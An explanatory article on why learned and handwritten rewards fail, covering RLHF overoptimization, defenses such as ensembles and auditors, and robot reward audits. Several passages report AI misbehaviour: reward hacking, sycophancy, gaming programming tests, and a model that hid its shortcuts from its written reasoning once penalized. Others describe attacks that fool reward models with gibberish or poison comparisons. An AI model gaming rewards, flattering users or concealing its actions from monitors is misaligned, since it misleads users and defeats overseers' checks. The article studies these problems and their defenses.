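A reward model trained on people's comparisons can learn to penalize water even if no engineer thought of it, as long as some of the comparisons involve water. Chatbot developers depend on such models because nobody can write a formula for a good answer. But a reward model is reliable only for outputs like those in its training data, and training a policy against it shifts the policy toward other outputs. The reward can therefore fail even if nothing outside the system changes.

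### From comparisons to a score

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) divides the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), into three steps. Developers first train a language model to imitate example answers. They then sample pairs of answers from this model, ask people to pick the better one in each pair, and train a reward model on the choices. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

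The second step usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which links choices to scores. For a prompt *x* and two answers $y_1$ and $y_0$, the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-[R(x,y_1)-R(x,y_0)]}}$$

If nine in ten people prefer the first answer, its score should be log 9, or about 2.2 points, higher than the second's. Training adjusts the reward model to maximize the probability it assigns to the choices people made. Only differences between scores matter, so even perfect data can't rule out adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt. This is a harmless case of partial identifiability.

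In the third step, the policy π maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures in units called nats how far the policy has moved. It is 0 if the policy still answers as the starting model does, and it grows as the policy favors answers that the starting model rarely gives. The coefficient β sets the price of moving.

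### A shift that training creates

A reward model is trained on human comparisons of the starting model's answers, but it has to score answers from a policy that keeps changing. Suppose it overrates answers with invented citations, which make up one in 10,000 of the starting model's answers. Only about 20 answers in 100,000 compared pairs would have them, so correcting the error would barely improve the reward model's fit to the comparisons. Policy training then makes such answers common because the reward model overrates them.

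More comparisons of the starting model's answers may not help. Ackermann and colleagues point out that a reward model usually can't represent human preferences exactly, so its best fit is a compromise that depends on which answers are common. Even with unlimited data from the starting model, the best fit for its answers is generally not the best fit for the new policy's answers. The two are guaranteed to match only at the first training step.

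### The rise and fall of the true score

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the harm from optimizing a policy too far against a learned reward model. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels, optimized policies against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model.

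They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-*n* sampling, which draws *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

with constants *a* and *b* fitted separately for each method and reward model. Both curves rise and then fall. The first peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*) and returns to 0 at *a*/*b*, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence. The second peaks at $e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to 0 at about 2.7 times that distance. Meanwhile the proxy score keeps rising, so a developer who watches only that score gets no warning. Researchers call this overoptimization.

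Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data with *n* up to 1,000, and it then predicted results up to *n* = 60,000. The KL divergence of best-of-*n* sampling is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so the test extended the KL range from about 6 nats to 10.

Random noise alone would not explain the fall in gold score. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the gold score, each extra proxy point brings half a point of gold score on average, so the gold score keeps rising with the proxy. Gao and colleagues conclude that the proxy's errors must be of some other kind.

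A larger policy did not overoptimize more. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the initial policy. In Pan and colleagues' traffic simulator, by contrast, larger networks found a harmful strategy that smaller ones missed. The KL penalty made the policy stop moving sooner but did not raise the gold score at any given distance, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

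The problem also occurs in methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's judgments as the true score.

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons help, but found no clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. If *K* is the permitted KL divergence, *M* the number of comparisons, σ the standard deviation of true scores, and *p* the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt, the gain is at most

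$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

With *p* = 0.01 and 10,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 5.3, so moving further than 5.3 nats cannot raise the ceiling. Ten times as many comparisons raise the ceiling by only 20 percent. The proof assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of the others, whereas a real reward model generalizes between similar answers. Still, the predicted shape explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model.

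### Correlated proxies

In these experiments, the proxy is good at first and becomes bad under optimization. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) formally defines this pattern. A proxy is *r*-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is *r* > 0 over the states and actions that some base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In traffic, average speed is a reasonable proxy because higher speeds go with shorter commutes when people drive normally. People almost never stop on a ramp indefinitely, so that case hardly affects the correlation.

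The definition leads to a guarantee. Let *g* be the amount by which a policy π improves on the base policy $\pi_0$ in true reward, and $\tilde g$ the amount by which it improves in proxy reward, each in standard deviations under the base policy. If μ lists a policy's discounted visit counts, scaled to add up to 1, then

$$g \ \ge\ \frac{\tilde g - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\pi_0})}}{r}$$

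The χ² divergence is the average of $\mu_\pi/\mu_{\pi_0} - 1$ under the new policy. If the proxy improves by one standard deviation and *r* = 0.9, the true reward is guaranteed to improve as long as χ² stays below 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3. With *r* = 0.5, the limit is about 1.3.

KL divergence grows much more slowly than χ² when a policy adopts rare behavior. If a policy spends 10 percent of its time on something the base policy does one time in a million, the KL divergence is about 1, but χ² is about 10,000. Laidlaw and colleagues also penalize changes in the states a policy reaches, because small changes in action can add up. In the glucose simulator, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy's actions, but the patient's glucose left the healthy range.

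The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. The two kinds of χ² penalty are the same for a chatbot that gives one answer.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
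| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato-watering gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

These figures use the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, which a designer could not observe. In the pandemic simulator, even the χ² penalty recovered little of the possible improvement, since training on the true reward reached −2.65.

The guarantee also compares two policies in the same environment, so it covers shifts that the policy creates but not changes in the environment itself, such as a flood. If the delivery robot's base policy takes the underpass, a penalty for departing from that policy is harmless on dry days. After a flood, the base policy drives into the water, and the penalty discourages the robot from taking the bridge.

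### Heavy-tailed errors

How well a KL penalty works depends on how often a reward model makes extreme errors. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding *t* shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of *t*. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the starting policy's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed, there are policies with arbitrarily high average proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy.

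The construction moves a tiny amount of probability to absurdly overrated outputs. Suppose the starting policy's reward exceeds *t* with probability 1/*t*². A new policy produces such outputs with probability 10/*t* and otherwise behaves as before, so they add at least 10 points to its average reward. The KL divergence is roughly

$$\frac{10}{t}\,\log\frac{10/t}{1/t^2} = \frac{10}{t}\log(10\,t)$$

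For *t* = 1,000,000, this is less than 0.0002 nats. The policy scores 10 points higher on the proxy, but only one output in 100,000 has changed. If the true reward is light-tailed, such a small change cannot improve it noticeably. If the proxy rewards followed a normal distribution with variance 1, the same method would require about 5*t* nats, or 5 million.

A χ² penalty would count against this policy, because its χ² divergence is about 100 however large *t* is. But if the probability of exceeding *t* were $1/t^{1.5}$, even the χ² divergence would shrink toward 0 as *t* grew. Capping the reward is a more direct remedy, because a bounded reward has no heavy tail.

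Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit. They concede that real errors are probably not independent of the true reward, and Gao and colleagues' falling curves suggest the same.

The reward models tested looked mostly light-tailed. One test searched for token sequences that the Starling 7B reward model scored unusually highly. Using the best one in 1 percent of answers would have added 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03 points. The heavy-tail theorem is therefore more relevant to future rewards than to these models. It proves that a bad policy exists, but not that training would produce it.

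### Ensembles

Several reward models may not all share the same exploitable errors. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compares averaging the models' scores with two more cautious rules, one that uses the lowest score, as in max-min planning, and one that lowers the score when the models disagree. With best-of-*n* sampling, neither cautious rule led to overoptimization, but averaging did when 25 percent of the labels were noisy. With reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small KL penalty to prevent it.

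Ensembles help less when their members make the same mistakes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles whose members were pretrained separately worked better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, but several kinds of reward hacking still exploited errors that all members shared. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a growing ensemble converges to the policy that is best for its members' average reward, including any bias they share. If each member's error has an independent part with variance 1 and a shared part with variance 0.25, averaging ten members reduces the variance from 1.25 to 0.35, but no number of members can reduce it below 0.25.

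### Retraining on reweighted data

Ackermann and colleagues instead derive the reward again from the old comparisons. Every so often they pause the policy's training and retrain the reward model, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to produce. For a pair with winning answer $y_w$ and losing answer $y_l$, the weight is

$$w = \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}$$

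The new method requires no new labels. On a summarization task, a 1-billion-parameter model's summaries beat the reference summaries 62.9 percent of the time after ordinary training and 73.6 percent after three rounds of the new method. A larger reward model judged the summaries, as in Gao and colleagues' study.

The weights may account for only part of the improvement. They vary so much that Ackermann and colleagues raise them to the power 0.001, which turns a ratio of a trillion into a weight of about 1.03. Their method also measures the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a set of single runs, ordinary training scored 59.6 percent, changing only this reference policy scored 67.5 percent, and the full method scored 71.7 percent. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore came without a new reward model.

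### Doubtful signs

A third repair changes how the policy learns from the reward model, rather than the reward model itself. Many training methods sample a group of answers to the same prompt and compute each answer's advantage, which is its score minus the group's average. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that the worst errors are those that reverse the advantage's sign.

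The last layer of a typical reward model multiplies a list of internal features *h* by a list of weights. For answer *j* with advantage $A_j$, the smallest change in those weights that could reverse the sign has size

$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h\rVert}$$

where $\bar h$ is the group's average. The method multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is the size of error to guard against. Suppose that two answers both lie at distance 2 from the average, with advantages of 0.5 and 0.1, and that ε = 0.1. Their values of Δ are 0.25 and 0.05, so the first advantage shrinks to 0.3 and the second becomes −0.1. The method thus reverses the most doubtful updates as well as weakening others.

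Ono and colleagues compared it with ordinary training and with an ensemble of three smaller reward models. The figures are the percentage of answers that beat a human reference.

| Task and model | Starting model | Ordinary training | Ensemble | Sign method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 72.0 |
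| Summaries, Qwen 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 91.2 |
| Chat, Qwen 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 48.6 |
| Chat, Qwen 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 50.8 |

The ensemble did worse than ordinary training on every summarization task, which contradicts the earlier finding that ensembles almost always help. Its members were smaller, to keep the total size equal, but it still did worse on the first task with larger members. The sign method helped most where ordinary training went badly wrong. It did not replace the KL penalty, because when the penalty was very small, the true score collapsed with or without the sign method. It also does not correct confident mistakes, since an answer that the reward model confidently overrates keeps almost its full weight.

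Comparing gains across the two papers would be misleading. Both tested Pythia 1B on the same summarization task with the same judge, but ordinary training scored 62.9 percent in one and 21.0 percent in the other, so the sign method had far more room to improve on it. The judge is also fallible. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train a chatbot directly on their gold reward model because they found that enough optimization could hack it too.

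### Meaningless text with high scores

An attacker can deliberately search for the reward model errors that ordinary policy training finds by accident. In Zhang, Huo and colleagues' *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026), an attacking language model learned through reinforcement learning to produce high-scoring text, using only the target reward model's scores as feedback. A scrambling step made the text meaningless to human readers.

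The main target ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. It gave GPT-5's reference answers an average score of 17.48. Outputs from two versions of the attack averaged 33.64 and 43.78, and all 800 outputs from the stronger version scored higher than the reference answer to the same prompt.

Strings of random tokens averaged −3.42 and never beat the reference, so the target did not overrate all unfamiliar input. Gleave and colleagues' runner likewise coped with opponents that moved at random but not with trained ones. In both cases, testing with random inputs would not have revealed the weakness.

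The attack ran without a KL penalty. With one, a chatbot in training would lose a lot of reward for writing text that its starting model almost never produces, as Kwa and colleagues' search also suggests. The penalty gives no protection where a reward model grades answers that outsiders submit, because it doesn't lower an attacker's score for submitting such text.

### Matched pairs and an edited reward

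Errors in readable text are harder for people to notice. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,203 pairs, each containing a good answer and a version of it with one deliberate flaw. The 13 kinds of flaw include fake authority, missing steps in an argument, flattery, answers to a different question, and polished style that hides mistakes. For 784 pairs about law, policy and compliance, lawyers prepared the good answers, a language model added the flaws, and law students checked the results. In these pairs, the good and flawed answers were almost exactly the same length, so length could not be used to identify the flawed ones.

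Eight public reward models scored the good answer higher in 68 to 84 percent of test pairs on average, but accuracy was far lower on some kinds of flaw. One model with 3 billion parameters scored the good answer higher in only 21 percent of pairs where the flawed answer left out necessary caveats. Larger models were not always more accurate, since one with 20 billion parameters averaged 80 percent and another with 3 billion averaged 83.

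The repair edits the last layer directly. For each of a model's three or four weakest patterns, Liu and colleagues average the difference in internal features between flawed and good answers, using only pairs that fooled the model. They then remove these directions from the list of weights *w*:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha P w$$

Here *P* keeps only the part of *w* that lies along those directions. Suppose a reward model gives 2 points for accuracy and 1 for flattery, and flattery is the direction to remove. With α = 1, flattery no longer affects the score, and with α = 1.25 it subtracts a quarter of a point.

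The edit raised the share of correct choices on the targeted patterns by an average of 21.1 percentage points, compared with 7.4 for the better of two versions of ordinary fine-tuning. Results on the other patterns changed little, with small losses for some models. But the method needs examples of each flaw, so it repairs only known weaknesses. A policy trained against the edited model could still find others.

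### A hacker and an auditor

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, automate the search for examples. They train a "hacker" to earn high scores from a frozen reward model and an "auditor" to recognize the hacker's answers from the reward model's internal features. The hacker also earns more for escaping detection, so both improve. The researchers then freeze the auditor and train an ordinary policy on the reward

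$$R_{\text{gated}}(x,y) = R(x,y)\,A(x,y)^{\gamma}$$

where *A* is the auditor's estimate, between 0 and 1, that the answer is genuine, and γ sets how severe the reduction is. The formula works as intended only for positive scores, because it would raise a negative score toward 0.

The results for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters show the drawbacks of each defense. The first column shows how often the model abandoned correct answers when a user disagreed, and the last shows how often it gamed programming tests.

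| Training | Sycophancy (%) | Helpfulness | Gaming (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.1 | 44.8 | 3.8 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 79.2 | 56.9 |
| With KL penalty | 53.8 | 70.1 | 43.7 |
| With ensemble | 49.8 | 66.9 | 40.6 |
| Reward model retrained on the hacker's answers | 43.1 | 70.4 | 32.3 |
| With auditor | 36.4 | 78.6 | 18.4 |

Unlike the other defenses, the auditor reduced sycophancy almost to its starting level with hardly any loss of helpfulness, but gaming was still almost five times as common as in the starting model. Hacking also spread between tasks. A model trained only to game programming tests became 22.5 percent more sycophantic, although it was not rewarded for sycophancy.

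Beigi and colleagues expect the frozen auditor to remain reliable because ordinary training tests it less severely than an opponent built to evade it would. But the gated reward also gives the policy an incentive to raise the auditor's estimate. The Go experiments are a reason for caution, since each frozen defense in them lost to a newly trained attacker.

Auditors can also start from a finished model. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's answers before and after RLHF and reconstructs a reward that would explain the change. The reconstructed rewards correlated with the real ones at 0.89 or higher, and the features the method flagged identified hacked answers with over 90 percent precision. Several rewards can explain the same policy, so the reconstruction is one plausible account of what the model learned in training.

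### Poisoned comparisons

An outsider can corrupt a reward model through its training data, much as an agent can by tampering with its own feedback. We can use the Bradley–Terry model to estimate how many false comparisons such an attack needs.

Suppose the delivery company collects 100,000 comparisons of trips, and only 50 of them pair a dry trip with a flooded one. If people choose the dry trip 95 percent of the time, the expected counts are 47.5 to 2.5, and the dry trip should score about 2.9 points higher (the log of 19). If an attacker adds 46 false votes for flooded trips, the counts become 47.5 to 48.5, and the flooded trip scores slightly higher. The false votes make up less than 0.05 percent of the data, so the reward model's overall accuracy would hardly change. Reversing an equally strong preference that appears in half of all comparisons would take about 45,000 false votes.

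Rare situations are therefore the easiest to poison, and they are also the ones that matter after a shift. The repairs described above offer limited protection. Every member of an ensemble trained on the poisoned data would learn the same reversal. If the policy began to choose flooded trips, reweighting would give more influence to the comparisons containing false votes. Enough false votes would make the reversed preference strong, and the sign method would treat it as reliable. A company could instead limit how many comparisons any one person supplies and collect extra ones from trusted people for dangerous situations.

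### A changed mix of rewards in GPT-4o

Developers also damage rewards without any attacker. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, confirm their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28 (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*).

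The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Changing the weights can weaken that check even if the signals themselves stay the same. Suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.2 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. With a weight of 30 percent on ratings, the honest answer wins by 0.76 to 0.69. At 40 percent, the flattering one wins by 0.72 to 0.68.

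Offline tests did not catch the problem. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that testers were told to judge tone and style but not explicitly told to check for sycophancy. Some sensed that the model was slightly off, but users rated the new version well in live comparisons, and OpenAI launched it. Those comparisons relied on users' approval, as the new reward did, so they were poorly suited to revealing that the model had learned to seek approval. The case also suggests that fresh feedback does not always improve a reward. OpenAI had derived its reward again from current users, but the older signal had restrained the sycophancy.

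### Penalties on written reasoning

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a different mistake, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning during one training run. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

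A model penalized for shortcuts that appear in its reasoning can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them. Developers who counted only the shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning would think the training had worked in either case. Monitoring the reasoning can help reveal a faulty reward, but it becomes less useful once training gives the model an incentive to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning.

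## Audits and physical trials of robot rewards

Engineers can audit a handwritten reward by choosing a few outcomes that everyone would rank the same way, such as a crash and a completed trip, and calculating the score of each. Developers have to probe a learned reward model with examples instead. Engineers can also train a robot on the handwritten reward in simulation and then run the robot on a real floor, which may expose faults in either the reward or the simulated physics.

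### Eight checks on driving rewards

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, audited the rewards in 19 research papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. They examined ten of the papers in detail, usually by corresponding with the authors. A reward that fails any of the first four checks below is faulty, while failing one of the last four is only a warning.

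| Check | What counts as a failure | Failures found |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward includes hints on how to drive, with no guarantee that they are harmless | 13 of 19 used hints, and 2 more arguably did |
| Order of preference | A drive that people agree is worse scores higher | 7 of 9 |
| Risk tolerance | Driving scores above parking at a crash rate people would not accept | 9 of 9 |
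| Loopholes | The reward encourages bad behavior seen in trained policies | One mild case |
| Missing outcomes | The reward ignores something that matters | Not counted |
| Redundant terms | Two terms measure the same outcome | Not counted |
| Trial-and-error tuning | Designers adjusted the reward until the policy behaved well | 8 of 8 |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits details such as the discount factor | 9 of 10 |

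The totals differ because a crash was impossible in one of the ten tasks, and only eight papers explained how their rewards were designed.

The hints included penalties for changing lanes and for leaving the center of the lane. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Potential-based shaping would have left the best policy unchanged, but none of the eight closely studied papers with hints discussed such a guarantee.

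Knox and colleagues checked the order of preference by comparing a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. The reward published with the driving simulator CARLA gives 1 point per meter of progress and 0.05 points for each km/h of speed gained. It deducts 2 points for moving fully into the opposite lane and 0.00002 for total collision damage. A car that drives 500 meters, reaches 60 km/h, swerves fully into the opposite lane and crashes scores 500 + 3 − 2 = 501. A parked car scores 0, so a car that crashed on every trip would score higher than one that never moved.

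### The crash rate at which driving and parking score the same

Two rewards ranked the parked car above the crash. For these, Knox and colleagues calculated an indifference point, the crash rate at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return. If *G* is the return of each outcome, the rate is

$$c = \frac{G_{\text{success}} - G_{\text{parked}}}{G_{\text{success}} - G_{\text{crash}}}$$

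One of the two rewards is for crossing an intersection. It gives 1 point for success and deducts 10 for a collision and 0.01 for every 0.2 seconds. A successful crossing takes about 4 seconds, or 20 steps, and scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A crash halfway scores −10 − 0.1 = −10.1. A parked car loses 0.01 points on each of 100 steps until the 20-second time limit, for a total of −1. The indifference point is then

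$$c = \frac{0.8-(-1)}{0.8-(-10.1)} = \frac{1.8}{10.9} \approx 0.165$$

Driving scores higher than parking unless the car crashes on more than about one trip in six. Each trip is about 20 meters long, so the threshold is one crash every 0.11 kilometers. The other reward, for driving through crowds, was the strictest of the nine, with an indifference point of one crash per 1.02 kilometers. Knox and colleagues roughly estimate that a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 goes about 2,000 times that far between crashes.

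To match that teenager, the intersection reward would have to break even at one crash in about 100,000 trips, which requires a collision penalty of about 180,000 points instead of 10. The break-even crash rate also depends on the time limit. Some versions of the task hide part of the intersection from the car and allow 60 seconds, so a parked car loses 3 points instead of 1. If a successful crossing still took 4 seconds, the same written reward would break even at a crash rate of 35 percent, higher than under the shorter limit.

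People often defend small collision penalties by arguing that a huge one would teach an untrained car never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting training with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves. The learning software can also undo a correct penalty. If it clips every reward to between −1 and 1, a collision penalty of −1,000,000 becomes −1, the same size as a reward of +1 for arriving.

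The figures depend on assumed speeds and route lengths, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing game, but modest changes to these assumptions would not close the gap with human drivers. Less obvious faults are harder to check for. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that nobody can manually verify that a driving reward never encourages bad behavior, and calls for automatic checks. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) offers a metric for how well a reward matches a person's preferences, but the result can mislead if the stated preferences do not reflect what the person believes.

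### Why tuning ties a reward to its simulator

Trial-and-error tuning is also common outside driving. Knox reports in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* that 92 percent of 24 expert practitioners had designed their most recent reward this way. Since a policy's behavior also depends on the simulated physics, the learning algorithm and the length of training, the tuned reward partly compensates for all three.

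Suppose a walking robot can use a fast gait, which earns 10 points for speed and takes 4 units of effort, or a careful one, which earns 9 points and takes 2 units. The engineer wants the careful gait and raises the penalty per unit of effort to 0.6, at which point the robot adopts it. The careful gait then scores 9 − 1.2 = 7.8 and the fast one 10 − 2.4 = 7.6. In a more accurate simulator, friction might raise the effort of the careful gait to 3 units and leave the fast one at 4. The careful gait's score would fall to 7.2, and a robot trained there on the same reward would learn the fast gait. The engineer would need a penalty above 1 to make the robot prefer the careful gait again.

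Knox found a similar effect in a small gridworld experiment that did not involve hardware. Rewards that performed best with one combination of algorithm, settings and task could be suboptimal with another. Revising a reward after a test is not always a mistake, because engineers can also learn from the test that the reward leaves out something they care about.

Rewards with fewer terms leave less to tune. Rewards for humanoid robots often have more than 20 terms, but *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) used a small set to train policies that walked on real robots.

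### A language model writes the reward and the physics

Engineers usually accept the risk of tuning in simulation because learning to walk takes tens of millions of interactions. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) estimates that this would take months of continuous operation on a physical robot, with heavy wear and many falls. Engineers often prepare a policy for simulator errors by using domain randomization, which varies properties such as friction and mass during training.

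In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write both the reward and the ranges of physics parameters used in simulation for a Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot. GPT-4 proposed rewards as code, the system trained a policy on each, and GPT-4 revised the code based on the results. The robot's target was to run at 2 meters per second on a 5-meter track.

| Reward | Simulated physics | Speed on the real robot (m/s) |
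|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no safety instructions | Fixed | 0.0 |
| GPT-4, with safety instructions | Fixed | 1.21 |
| GPT-4, with safety instructions | GPT-4's ranges, no tested limits | 0.09 |
| GPT-4, with safety instructions | GPT-4's ranges, within tested limits | 1.66 |
| Written by people | Ranges set by people | 1.32 |

In simulation, the reward without safety instructions produced a faster policy than the reward with them, at 1.83 meters per second compared with 1.70. The robot had learned to run with three feet and its hip dragging on the ground. On the real track, it fell on its face at the starting line.

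The reward in the first row adds a score for speed to small penalties for jerky actions and rotation, and has no term for posture. The safer reward multiplies scores for speed, height, orientation, joint limits and smoothness. A robot whose torso is 0.14 meters too low and tilted by 30 degrees scores about 0.50 for height and 0.075 for orientation, so it keeps less than 4 percent of the reward however fast it runs. GPT-4 wrote these terms with help from the safety instructions, which called for a level torso at a height of 0.34 meters and smooth leg movements.

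The reward also influenced the physics ranges. Ma and colleagues changed one physical property at a time and recorded the values at which the policy trained on the safer reward still succeeded. For gravity, they searched changes of up to 10 meters per second squared in either direction and kept a range of 1. GPT-4 then chose narrower ranges within these limits, such as 0.2 for gravity. When it chose without the limits, 15 of the 16 resulting policies moved so jerkily that they were dangerous, and many tripped the motors' protective cutoff. A different reward would produce a different gait that might tolerate different conditions, so engineers who change the reward should also rederive the ranges.

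The middle rows of the table share a reward, so the differences between them come from the simulated physics. The first two rows share their physics, so their results differ because of the safety instructions. But this does not prove the reward alone was at fault in the first row. The dragging gait scored well only because a robot could run fast in the simulator with its hip on the ground. More accurate contact physics might have made that gait slow in simulation too, and the original reward might then have produced a normal run. Ma and colleagues did not test this.

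*DrEureka* also does not show how often such rewards fail. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) counted failures in 20 simulated hand-manipulation tasks. Of the rewards written by Eureka, the method DrEureka builds on, 10.4 percent led agents to score highly while failing the task, and 21.2 percent gave no useful learning signal.

### Heat and noise that the simulator left out

A policy can walk well on hardware at first and still fail later. Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026), in *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, trained a Unitree Go2 with a standard walking reward and had it carry 5 kilograms at 1 meter per second. After 19 minutes, a motor overheated and the robot shut down. In a room 4 °C warmer, a policy trained with a heat penalty walked for 174 minutes, until the battery ran out.

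The standard reward already penalized joint power and its uneven distribution, but the robot stops when its hottest motor reaches about 86 °C. Penalizing temperature directly gives a weak signal because motors warm slowly. A 10-watt change in a motor's heating changes its temperature by only half a degree in 20 seconds, but eventually by about 20 degrees. Ségas and colleagues therefore built a thermal model that predicts the temperature at which each motor will settle if the robot keeps its current gait, and penalized the highest predicted temperatures.

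The simulation predicted that, with the 5-kilogram load and air at 30 °C, the hottest motor would settle at 131 °C under the standard reward and 72 °C under the new one. The real robot's gait raised the second prediction by 4.6 °C, and the thermal model's average error was below 1 °C, so the choice of reward mattered far more than the remaining errors in the physics. A plain penalty on squared torque achieved much of the improvement, with a prediction of 80 °C. The original simulator did not compute temperature, so engineers had to extend the model before any reward could penalize heat directly.

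The new reward could have created its own loophole. In the thermal model, moving faster cools the motors, so a robot could have lowered its penalty by exceeding the commanded speed. Ségas and colleagues prevented this by calculating the cooling from the commanded speed instead of the actual speed.

Ségas and colleagues report that an earlier method of penalizing motor heat, from *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot* (2026), extended a loaded robot's walk from 7 to 27 minutes but tended to produce cautious postures even when the motors were cool. *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance* (2026) instead uses a penalty that is almost zero for cool motors and rises steeply above about 50 °C. Like the delivery robot's water term, such a penalty has no visible effect in tests that never reach the conditions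 it was designed for.

Müller, Knoop and colleagues (2025) report in *Olaf* that the small motors in the costumed neck of Disney's walking snowman robot often overheated in early experiments, and that the robot's footsteps were too loud for the character. To prevent overheating, they added a thermal model and a penalty that applies when a motor warms too quickly given how close it is to its temperature limit. To reduce the noise, they penalized sudden changes in the feet's vertical speed. They had to cap this penalty because the physics engine can produce unrealistically large changes at contact, which would have destabilized training.

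When the simulator's physics is wrong, engineers can also fix the simulator and leave the reward unchanged. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) describes a loop that runs a policy on the robot, adjusts the simulator until the simulated motion matches the robot's, and trains again. This can correct the simulated motion, but it does not add objectives missing from the reward, such as a penalty for loud footsteps.

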